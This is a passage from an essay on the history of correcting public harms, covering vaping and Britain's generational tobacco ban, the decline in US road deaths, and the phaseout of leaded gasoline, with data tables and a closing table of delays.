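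Many former smokers still use nicotine. ONS found that 9.9% of people aged 16 and over in Great Britain vaped in 2025, more than smoked. Vapes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and the BBC's *Vapers overtake smokers for first time in Britain* reports that Britain's National Health Service considers them to carry a small fraction of the risk of cigarettes. The effects of lifetime vaping are still unknown because nobody has vaped for that long. The epidemiologist John Britton, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to ONS stats on adult smoking habits in the UK*, credits the move to vaping with "unprecedented reductions" in British smoking.

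The randomized trials support Britton's view, at least for smokers who want to quit. But vaping can't fully explain the decline in British smoking. ASH's *Smoking Statistics Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) reports that the share of British adults who have never smoked rose from 46.7% in 2011 to 63.5% in 2024, which means that much of the decline comes from people never starting. Australia has restricted vape sales to pharmacies, and Chapman reports that both smoking and vaping are falling there.

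Britain has also decided to end legal sales gradually. Under the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, as the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) explains. The ban begins on January 1, 2027, when the oldest people in that group turn 18. Anyone who can already buy cigarettes legally will keep that right, and the minimum age will in effect rise by a year every year. In October 2026 the government also extended the ban on sales to under-18s to cover all vapes and nicotine products.

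Hardly any evidence exists yet on how well a generational ban works. New Zealand passed one in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. The Maldives has had one since November 2025. The closest well-studied measure is the American minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* (Tam, Crippen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it could prevent up to 526,000 early deaths by 2100 if states enforce it fully. Most of those deaths would otherwise come decades from now, because the people these laws keep from smoking are still young.

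## Road deaths: separating reform from other causes of the fall

Car crashes kill quickly and the cause is clear, whereas smoking took decades to kill and people argued about whether it was the cause. It is much harder to say how much reform contributed to the decline in road deaths, because American driving had been getting safer per mile for decades before Congress regulated cars. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), except the 2025 estimate, which comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

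| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,523 | 3.25 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* counts deaths differently and starts from a lower rate in 1923 (18.65), but shows almost the same fall over the century, 93%.

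Congress passed the main safety laws in 1966. Deaths per mile driven fell by an average of 3.1% a year from 1923 to 1966, but by only 2.6% a year from 1966 to 2024. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 2024 would have been about 0.90 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles instead of 1.19, which would imply that federal regulation slowed the decline.

But the old trend is a poor counterfactual. It had already reversed, with the rate rising 12% between 1961 and 1966. Many of the early gains also came from changes that can happen only once, such as paving roads, installing traffic lights and putting brakes on all four wheels. In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed found that countries with more vehicles per person had fewer deaths per vehicle, so some of the early decline may have been what normally happens as a country gets used to cars.

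### From bad drivers to survivable crashes

For the first half of the century, most safety officials blamed crashes on bad driving and responded with education, licensing and fines. They were partly right. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) cites an often-repeated statistic that driver error or misbehavior contributes to as many as 90% of road deaths. Pittsburgh's managers had blamed careless workers for a similar share of accidents, 95%.

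Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, wanted to know why some people lived. In the 1940s he studied people who had survived falls from great heights, and concluded that the body can withstand enormous forces if they are spread over enough distance and area. William Haddon, a doctor in New York State's health department, developed this into a general method. He treated injury as the result of energy reaching the body, and looked for changes to the person, the vehicle and the surroundings that could reduce harm before, during and after a crash.

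Suppose a drunk driver skids into a pole. Police might have stopped him earlier, and better brakes might have prevented the skid. During the crash, a seat belt, a steering column that collapses or a pole that breaks away could save his life. Afterwards, a fuel tank that doesn't leak and an ambulance that comes quickly would help. Most of these measures work no matter how foolishly he drove.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made the public case against car design in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. By September, President Johnson had signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the federal government set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. The Highway Safety Act required states to run safety programs in areas such as licensing, road design and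 ambulances, or risk losing some of their federal highway money. Haddon became the first head of the agency that later became NHTSA.

The first vehicle standards took effect on January 1, 1968, and the agency added to and tightened them over the following decades. It also checked whether they worked. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, counts 82 evaluations of individual standards and devices since 1975. This process is about as close as any of these cases comes to the step-by-step correction in the argument for confidence.

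### Air bags, and how the fight over them spread seat belts

Most Americans didn't wear the belts in their cars, so the government proposed in 1969 that cars should protect occupants even if they did nothing, in practice with air bags. Carmakers objected to the cost and doubted the technology. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, who ran Ford, met with President Nixon to complain, and his administration delayed the rule. A later administration issued a new rule in 1977, and the Reagan administration canceled it in 1981. Insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation.

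Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a compromise in 1984. Carmakers would have to phase in air bags or automatic belts unless states with two thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring seat belt use. Carmakers now had a strong reason to want such laws, and they paid for campaigns to get them. Many states passed one, but too few of the laws met the government's conditions, so the requirement for air bags or automatic belts stayed as well. Congress later required air bags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, almost thirty years after the first proposal.

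Some of the industry's caution was reasonable. Early air bags killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived, and designers needed years to reduce the danger. But the delay was far longer than testing required. The belt laws that resulted from the fight probably saved more people than the air bags did. Kahane estimates that the lives saved each year by all vehicle safety technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because people started wearing belts that had been in their cars for years.

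### How the lives-saved model works

Researchers cannot directly count the people saved by seat belts, because the register of fatal crashes leaves out crashes that kill no one. Kahane's model estimates their number from the number of people who died. If a device cuts the risk of death by 45%, then for every 55 users who died, 100 would have died without it, so the device saved 45. In general, the number saved is the number of deaths among users multiplied by *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the device's effectiveness (0.45 here).

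The result depends heavily on *e*. If the device cut the risk by only 35%, the same 55 deaths would imply about 30 lives saved instead of 45.

Comparing belted and unbelted people would give a badly inflated figure for *e*. According to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, about 91% of people wore belts in 2024, but 48% of the car and light-truck occupants who died were not wearing one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that unbelted people died at about nine times the rate of belted people. A belt that cuts the risk by 45% would account for a ratio of only 1.8. Most of the remaining difference is probably because people who don't wear belts are also more likely to speed, drive drunk or drive late at night.

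NHTSA's researchers have several methods for dealing with this problem. One, called *double-pair comparison*, compares two people in the same car. Suppose that in crashes where neither front-seat occupant wore a belt, 100 drivers died for every 100 passengers. In crashes where only the driver wore one, 55 drivers died for every 100 passengers. The passengers went through the same crashes as the drivers, so their deaths provide a measure of crash severity, and the belt must have cut the driver's risk by about 45%.

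Modern cars have many devices, and the model removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. Kahane illustrates this with 381 belted drivers who died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags:

| Device removed | Estimated cut in risk | Deaths without it | Lives it saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag | 25.3% | 510 | 129 |
| Lap and shoulder belt | 42% | 879 | 369 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 1,000 | 121 |

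Together the three devices saved 619 of 1,000 drivers. Removing them in a different order would give the same total but divide it differently among the devices.

Applied to every year from 1960 to 2012, the model gives 613,501 lives saved. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, or 54%. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the same period. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles, including greater use of belts, would have cut it by 56% on their own, and that everything else would have cut it by 57%. (The two effects multiply, so 44% of the original risk times 43% leaves 19%.)

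Vehicle safety and other factors mattered at different times. Most of the improvement from other factors came between 1965 and 1975, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and the government built much of the interstate highway network. Vehicle safety accounts for about four fifths of the proportional decline after 1983.

In a shorter paper with the same title, Kahane calls the central inference "a leap of faith" and concedes that if deaths had kept climbing towards 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of those deaths. NHTSA was also judging its own work. In addition, the total covers technologies whether or not a law required them. For example, carmakers had generally improved their door locks before the federal standard, and the model's estimate for those locks is 42,135 lives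 saved. Seat belts are better evidence for reform, because few people wore them until states required it.

### Whether drivers gave back the gains

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety regulation had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers who feel safer will drive faster or less carefully because a crash would harm them less. He estimated how the death rate had varied with income, alcohol consumption, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors between 1947 and 1965. He then used those relationships to predict what the rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the new standards. The actual rate was about the same as the prediction. Somewhat fewer car occupants died than he had predicted, but more pedestrians did.

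Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new devices, and Peltzman concluded that careless driving had canceled this benefit. But in 1972 many of the cars on the road were still older than the standards, and hardly anyone wore a belt. Kahane later estimated that occupant deaths that year would have been only about 5% higher without the devices. Most of the savings Peltzman looked for probably hadn't happened yet, and a 5% effect is easy to miss in seven years of national data.

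Drivers would also have to drive much more dangerously to cancel the effect of a belt. If a belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, they would need to have 82% more crashes of the same severity. Pedestrians have no belts, so their deaths should then have risen sharply as belt use spread. But the Congressional Research Service reports that pedestrian deaths fell from 7,516 in 1975 to 4,735 in 2013. People were walking less, which may explain part of the fall but is unlikely to have hidden an 82% increase.

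More careful tests mostly contradict Peltzman too. In the late 1970s, Leon Robertson compared cars of different ages and found that those built to the federal standards were no more dangerous to pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state belt laws in 2003 and found no significant evidence that the laws made people drive less carefully, but they also found that belt use saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA's figures implied. One possible reason is that the people who buckle up only when a law requires it are not the ones who have the worst crashes.

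Peltzman's idea fits some devices better than others. *Analyzing road safety in the United States* (Oster and Strong, 2013) describes studies suggesting that drivers with anti-lock brakes drive faster and brake later, and concludes that these brakes have had at best a marginal effect on safety. Drivers can feel better brakes every day, but they don't notice a collapsible steering column, which only makes a difference in a crash.

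### Recessions, roads, medicine and drink

The Congressional Research Service identifies four abrupt falls in the death rate between 1970 and 2013, all of which coincided with recessions. In 2009 Americans drove 0.7% fewer miles than in 2008, but deaths fell 9.5%. Recessions seem to particularly reduce the most dangerous driving, including drunk driving. The Secretary of Transportation nonetheless cited the falls of those years as evidence that the department's safety efforts were working. Deaths stopped falling once the economy recovered.

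The 16% fall in deaths in 1974 is even harder to interpret, because a recession, a fuel shortage and a new national speed limit of 55 miles per hour coincided that year. But recessions explain the timing of the falls much better than they explain why the death rate is so much lower than it was fifty years ago, since deaths usually level off or rise again after a recession ends.

Other changes lasted longer. Interstate highways, which have no intersections and keep opposing traffic apart, carried 17% of all miles driven in 1975 and 25% in 2014. Ambulances arrived sooner, and surgeons saved more of the injured. Government policy was partly responsible for the roads and ambulances. Drivers under 25 also fell from 22.6% of license holders in 1975 to 12.5% in 2013 as the baby boomers aged, which was not a result of policy.

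Drink-driving law is the hardest of these to assess from national figures. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. In 1984, Congress pushed the states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money. Kahane reports that the share of deaths involving a drunk driver fell from more than 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. It was still 30% in 2024.

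Measured per mile, road deaths clearly count as a corrected harm, even if every other improvement was luck, because safer vehicles and seat belts alone cut the risk to occupants by more than half, and governments can take credit for much of that. The case is weaker per person, because Americans now drive much more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that deaths per person fell by 44% between 1975 and 2024, which is less than half.

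### Britain, Sweden and Vision Zero

Before the mid-1960s the United States had the safest roads in the world, according to Oster and Strong. By 2002 it was tenth in deaths per mile. Official counts for Britain and Sweden show how far it has fallen behind:

| Country | Deaths in 1966 | Deaths in 2024 | Change | Deaths per 100,000 people in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50,894 | 39,254 | −23% | 11.5 |
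| Great Britain | 7,985 | 1,602 | −80% | 2.4 |
| Sweden | about 1,300 | about 210 | −84% | 2.0 |

Traffic roughly tripled in Britain too, so traffic growth does not explain the gap between the two countries. Americans drive about twice as many miles per person as the British, which accounts for part of the difference in the last column, but they are also about two and a half times as likely to die per mile driven.

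Britain and Sweden acted earlier or more firmly than the United States on how people drive. Britain introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967. Deaths and serious injuries then dropped sharply on weekend nights but hardly changed during commuting hours, which is good evidence that the law caused the drop. The effect faded as drivers learned how rarely police tested anyone. Sweden made wearing front-seat belts compulsory in 1975 and Britain did so in 1983, while New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to wear them. Britain also uses speed cameras widely. The Congressional Research Service notes that automated enforcement and motorcycle helmet laws have met public opposition in the United States.

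In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. The policy made the people who design and run the road system responsible for preventing such harm even when road users make mistakes. Planners therefore set speeds according to the force a body can survive. Where cars mix with pedestrians, the recommended limit is 30 kilometers per hour (about 19 miles per hour). In a 2009 analysis of German crashes, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander found that a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour was more than five times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hit as one traveling at 30. Sweden also put cable barriers between opposing lanes on busy rural roads, which cut deaths there by roughly three quarters.

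Vision Zero's overall effect is less impressive than its reputation. Sweden aimed to halve road deaths by 2007, but still had 471 that year, down from 541 in 1997. The sharpest fall came between 2008 and 2010, during a recession. From 1997 to 2024, deaths fell by about 3.4% a year in Sweden and 3.0% a year in Britain, which had no such national policy. Swedish deaths had already been falling by 2.8% a year in the three decades before 1997. The barriers and lower speeds almost certainly saved lives, but Sweden's low death rate owes at least as much to what it did before 1997. Adopting the goal alone achieves little. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to end traffic deaths by 2025, but had more of them at the end of the decade than at the start.

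### How progress stalled in the United States

Some American reforms were later reversed. By 1975, nearly every state required motorcyclists to wear helmets, because the Highway Safety Act let the government withhold money from states that didn't. Congress removed that penalty in 1976, and about half the states repealed or weakened their laws within a few years. In 2024, 6,228 motorcyclists died, and about a third of them were not wearing helmets.

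Pedestrian deaths rose 38% between 2015 and 2022, from 5,494 to 7,593, while all other road deaths rose 17%. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, suggest that larger vehicles are one reason. They cite research that tall, blunt front ends raise a pedestrian's risk of death by about 44% compared with low, sloping ones. They also report that the share of pedestrian crashes that killed someone rose from 4% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2024. Vehicle shape can explain only a small part of that increase. Even if every car had changed from a low front to a tall one, a 4% risk would have risen to less than 6%. More crashes on fast rural roads and a 2016 change in how the government samples crashes may also have contributed.

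Carmakers designed most of the devices in Kahane's model to protect the people inside the vehicle. Only 2,936 of the 613,501 people saved were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Competition for customers gives carmakers more reason to protect occupants than to protect the people their vehicles hit.

In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than in 2019, yet deaths rose by 7%. They rose by another 11% in 2021, to 43,230. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US traffic deaths fall in first half of 2026* that experts believe drivers on emptier roads thought police were less likely to ticket them, and that more people drove after drinking or taking drugs. The US death rate rose much more than in other developed countries. In Britain, deaths fell from 1,752 in 2019 to 1,460 in 2020. American cars had not become less safe in a single year, so the surge suggests that much of the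 earlier progress depended on enforcement and habits that could weaken quickly.

Deaths have since come down. Jackson and colleagues project 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, 7% fewer than in 2024, using state counts that run slightly higher than the federal ones. California alone accounts for nearly half of the decrease. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates that 16,750 road users of all kinds died in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier. Deaths in the second quarter fell by only 0.2%, a decrease that a later revision could easily erase. The rate for the half-year was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as in the first half of 2014.

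## Leaded gasoline: removing a product its makers defended

Cars also did harm through their exhaust. From the 1930s to the mid-1970s, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead, which damages the brain and nerves. People took it in from air, dust and food. The lead in an ordinary child's blood caused no symptoms a doctor would have noticed. For forty years, the makers of leaded gasoline paid the scientists who did nearly all the research on whether it was dangerous.

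### Why refiners added lead

Fuel that ignites too early makes an engine "knock" and lose power. Higher-octane fuel resists knock, so engineers can build engines that compress it more and produce more power. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher under Charles Kettering at General Motors (GM), found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, costing about a penny, prevented knock in a gallon of fuel. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive under a name that avoided the word "lead".

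Midgley said in 1925 that no available material other than lead would prevent engine knock. Kovarik (2005) shows in *ETHYL* that he knew otherwise. GM had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and about two dozen other countries were using it in 1925. The cost of alcohol is less clear, since Midgley had put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon in 1921, while the Ford Motor Company reported 10 to 20 cents in 1925. Lead may well have been the cheapest option, and Midgley expected to make three cents on every gallon.

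### The 1924 deaths and the federal conference

Workers who made tetraethyl lead were exposed to far higher doses than drivers were. In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began hallucinating and became violent. Five died within about a week. Others had already died at GM and DuPont plants, but hardly anyone outside the companies had connected the deaths. Estimates of the death toll across the three sites range from about 13 to 19. Midgley said the victims had failed to follow instructions.

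The deaths made front pages, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. The Surgeon General then called a conference in Washington for May 20, 1925. A few identifiable victims had forced the government to discuss a danger to millions. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead, pointed out that officials could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country.

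The main disagreement was over who had the burden of proof. Several doctors wanted leaded gasoline off the market until someone had shown it was safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the industry should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Needleman and Gee argue in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that this put the burden back on the doctors. The doctors had little chance of proving harm, because leaded gasoline had been on sale for only 27 months and lead poisoning can take years to appear.

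The conference ended after less than seven hours, and Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider and longer use might prove more dangerous. It urged the government to continue the research, but the Public Health Service never did.

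### Kehoe and the missing comparison group

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, did most of the research instead. He ran a laboratory funded by Ethyl, GM and DuPont, and was Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe held that everyone naturally absorbs some lead, that the body can cope with it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, and said the public was far below it.

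Kehoe's evidence that lead was natural came from poor comparisons. At GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, he found lead both in men who handled tetraethyl lead and in men who didn't, and concluded that it was a normal part of the body. Critics objected that both groups worked in a contaminated factory. He then tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, but they ate from dishes that contained lead. Needleman (1998), who gives this account in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, was a longtime opponent of the lead industry, but the flaw is plain from the studies' design.

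A harm that affects everyone is very hard to detect in this way. Suppose a disease would affect 10 in 1,000 people without lead pollution, but affects 20 in 1,000 ordinary city residents and 25 in 1,000 lead workers. A study that compares the workers with the residents will find 5 extra cases per 1,000 among the workers, but it will miss the 10 extra cases per 1,000 among the residents because it treats their rate as normal. Doll and Hill could compare smokers with people who had never smoked, but by the 1950s no American city had residents who had never breathed leaded exhaust.

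### Patterson's distinction between typical and natural

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem by accident while measuring lead isotopes to date the earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep it out. This let him measure lead accurately in very old or remote material, including dated layers of Greenland ice, ancient mummies and tuna from deep in the Pacific. The older samples provided an unexposed comparison group, which could not be found among living people.

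In a 1965 article, Patterson argued that other scientists had confused *typical* levels of lead with *natural* ones. According to published accounts of his work, modern bodies contained between 100 and 600 times the preindustrial amount. This removed the main reason for thinking typical levels were safe, because people could hardly have evolved to tolerate an amount of lead they had only recently begun to absorb. It did not prove that those levels were harmful.

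Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson later wrote that visitors from Ethyl had tried to buy him with research money. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then ended their contracts with him.

Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, despite growing traffic. Needleman points out that more of the early samples came from industrial sites, which may explain the whole decline. Patterson rejected the idea of a threshold and said the body responds to lead by degrees, with classical poisoning at one extreme. Other scientists took years to accept this. When the National Research Council set up a committee on airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson out and let employees of DuPont and Ethyl help write the report.

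### Lead in children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, then a child psychiatrist in Boston, found a way to study lead's effects on children without an unexposed group. Blood mainly shows recent exposure, so a child who took in a lot of lead at age two may have a typical blood lead level at seven, but baby teeth store lead for years. Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren and compared those who had more lead with those who had less. After adjusting for family background, they reported in 1979 that the high-lead children scored about five points lower on IQ tests and did worse in class. Poverty could have confounded the result if the adjustment was incomplete, but researchers in other countries later found similar effects.

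In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. EPA's scientific advisers dismissed the charge. Another complaint in 1991, which Kovarik traces to a law firm that represented Ethyl, led to a federal misconduct inquiry. Investigators found errors in how the study described its methods, but no misconduct. The second complaint came too late to save leaded gasoline in the United States, but Needleman worried that such treatment would deter younger scientists from studying commercial products.

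### How catalytic converters started the phaseout

The phaseout began instead because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. Carmakers had chosen converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in cars' emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. The platinum surface helps turn these gases into less harmful ones. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed gas stations to sell unleaded fuel. EPA required them to do so, and cars with converters went on sale from the 1975 model year.

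In December 1973 EPA also limited lead in gasoline to protect health. The average gallon then contained about 2.2 grams. Refiners had to cut this to 1.7 grams in 1975 and, by steps, to 0.5 grams in 1979, though EPA later postponed the last step to October 1980. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. An appeals court panel threw out the limits, but in 1976 the full court restored them, five to four. It ruled that EPA could act on a risk without waiting for proof of harm, and could consider gasoline together with other sources of lead. The ruling meant that the makers of lead additives could no longer win by pointing to gaps in the evidence, as they had for half a century.

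The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey soon provided better evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, lead in gasoline fell by about 50%, and the average blood lead level fell by 37%. If no other source of lead had changed, gasoline would have supplied about three quarters of the lead in people's blood. But other sources, such as lead solder in food cans, may also have been declining. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) controlled for other sources and estimated gasoline's share at about half.

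A shared downward trend would be weak evidence by itself, but blood lead also rose every summer, when people drove more, which a slow change in diet or housing would not explain. In separate experiments, researchers altered the isotopes in gasoline lead so they could recognize it in people's blood, and reached a similar estimate.

### Why large refiners changed sides

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits, and in February 1982 EPA asked for comments on relaxing them. Many refiners did not welcome this, although they had long opposed such limits. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* gives two reasons. The public strongly opposed weaker limits, and refiners who had already invested in making octane without lead did not want to help competitors who hadn't. In 1977 Congress had given small refineries looser limits, and the smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead per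 gallon when large ones had to meet a limit of 0.5.

After receiving hundreds of comments, many from health specialists, EPA decided to tighten the rules instead. In October 1982 it set a single limit of 1.1 grams per leaded gallon, which small refiners had to meet by July 1983. A group of 13 small refiners sued. Exxon, Texaco, Gulf and Sun supported EPA in court, even though Exxon, as Standard Oil of New Jersey, had helped found Ethyl. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new limit in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983).

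The new limit was set per leaded gallon, whereas the earlier limit of 0.5 grams was an average over all of a refinery's gasoline, leaded and unleaded. Under the earlier limit, each leaded gallon could contain 1 gram if half of the refinery's gasoline was leaded, and 2 grams if only a quarter was, so total lead would not have to fall as drivers switched to unleaded fuel. EPA estimated that the new limit would reduce lead use in 1990 by 58% compared with the old one.

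### Trading lead credits

The 1982 rules also let refineries trade lead credits. Suppose one refinery makes 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter, with 0.9 grams of lead in each. That is 2 million grams less than the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows, and the refinery can sell the difference as credits to a second refinery, which can then make 10 million gallons with 1.3 grams in each. Together they use 22 million grams, the same as if both had met the limit exactly. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) reports that credits typically cost less than a cent a gram at first, so the second refinery would typically pay less than $20,000 and could put off buying expensive equipment.

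The industry had split before trading began, because only some refiners had invested. Trading made the split easier to manage because large refiners could sell credits, small ones could buy them to gain time, and the White House could present a stricter rule as a market reform. By the second quarter of 1987, refiners were trading credits equal to more than half of all the lead they used.

Unlike the later sulfur dioxide program, the lead program had no fixed cap, and anyone whose gasoline contained less lead per gallon than the limit earned credits. Hundreds of service stations earned them by adding alcohol to leaded gasoline. Under a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, a station could buy 1,000 gallons containing 1,100 grams of lead and add 100 gallons of alcohol. The mixture was allowed 1,210 grams, so the station could sell credits for the other 110. This was a legitimate way to replace leaded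 fuel. But by early 1986 about 600 of these blenders were reporting trades, compared with about 250 ordinary refineries, and the blenders' reports were full of errors. EPA had to process many of the reports by hand, which gave cheats time to sell invalid credits and disappear.

### The 1985 study and the 90% cut

Lead use fell more slowly after 1982 than EPA had predicted. Leaded gasoline was about seven cents a gallon cheaper at the pump, and a 1983 EPA survey found that drivers were putting it into about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel. This added lead to the air and destroyed the vehicles' converters. EPA's economists therefore studied a much lower limit of 0.1 grams.

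To estimate the cost, Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model that finds the cheapest way for the country's refineries to meet demand. They ran it with the existing limit and again with the lower one, then took the difference in cost. They estimated that the lower limit would keep 172,000 children from exceeding 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in 1986. They valued each case avoided at about $3,500 ($900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching), or about $600 million in total.

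| Effect of the lower limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of refining | 608 |
| Benefit: children's medical care and extra teaching | 600 |
| Benefit: less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Benefit: better fuel economy | 187 |
| Benefit: less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Benefit: lower blood pressure in men (not used in the decision) | 5,897 |

Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. By these figures, the maintenance and fuel savings alone exceed the cost of refining, so the country would have gained from removing lead even if it had been harmless to people. The estimate for children was low because it left out any permanent damage to intelligence and any benefit to children who would have been below 25 micrograms anyway. The largest figure depended on new research linking lead to high blood pressure, and EPA did not rely on it because other scientists had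 not yet had time to examine the research. Without that figure, benefits were still about three times the cost.

In 1982, EPA dropped the Reagan administration's idea of relaxing the limits. This study, which people sometimes credit with that decision, came later and justified much tighter limits. EPA had first looked at reaching 0.1 grams by 1988, but the analysis suggested that refiners could do it sooner with equipment they already had. In March 1985 EPA ordered them to cut lead from 1.1 grams to 0.5 by July and to 0.1 by January 1986, a reduction of just over 90% in ten months. *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Clark 1987) credits the study with $6.7 billion in additional net benefits, the largest gain from any of EPA's 15 major analyses in those years. A similar study in 1973 might have found against the first limits, since the national blood survey had not yet taken place.

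To ease the change, EPA let refiners who cut lead ahead of schedule in 1985 bank credits for use in 1986 and 1987. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) estimated that this would save more than $200 million. Refiners banked credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than EPA had predicted, so some of the reduction came earlier than the rules required.

### The fall in blood lead, and what remains

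American children had an average of 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in 1978 and 3.6 by the mid-1990s. By 2017–2018 the average for young children was about 0.7. If leaded gasoline supplied half of the 1978 level, removing it explains about two thirds of the fall to 3.6. Limits on lead in paint and food cans probably account for much of the rest of that fall.

Reform deserves more credit for this decline than for the decline in road or workplace deaths. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refiners caused only about 36% of the reduction in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest happened as drivers replaced old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. Those cars needed it because the Clean Air Act had led to catalytic converters, so regulation was behind that part too. Refiners had no strong reason to give up a cheap additive on their own. Leaded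 gasoline clearly counts as a corrected harm, and regulators tightened the limits in steps as the evidence improved, although much of the credit belongs to a law aimed at other pollutants.

The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, when it made up less than 1% of sales. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery. Many children in poorer countries still absorb lead from other sources.

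The American ban exempted aircraft, and most small planes with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. They are now the largest source of lead in the country's air. EPA formally found in 2023 that these emissions endanger public health, and the aviation industry and its federal regulator aim to end them by 2030. Lead does not break down, so lead from old exhaust remains in city soil, especially near busy roads, and children can still swallow it with dust.

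## Adding up what delay cost

In each of the five cases, someone with relevant knowledge warned of the harm decades before it fell by half. The table shows when that warning came, when the evidence was good enough to act on, and the year by which the rate had halved from its level when serious reform began.

| Harm and measure | First credible warning | Sufficient evidence | Rate halved | Warning to evidence | Evidence to halving | Total delay |
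|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work accidents (US deaths per worker) | 1877 | 1910 | about 1940 | 33 years | 30 years | 63 years |
| City smoke (London, smoke in the air) | 1661 | 1952 | about 1963 | 291 years | 11 years | 302 years |
| Smoking (share of US adults) | 1939 | 1950 | by 2008 | 11 years | 58 years | 69 years |
| Road deaths (US, per mile driven) | 1942 | 1965 | 1983 | 23 years | 18 years | 41 years |
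| Leaded gasoline (lead in Americans' blood) | 1922 | 1979 | about 1984 | 57 years | 5 years | 62 years |

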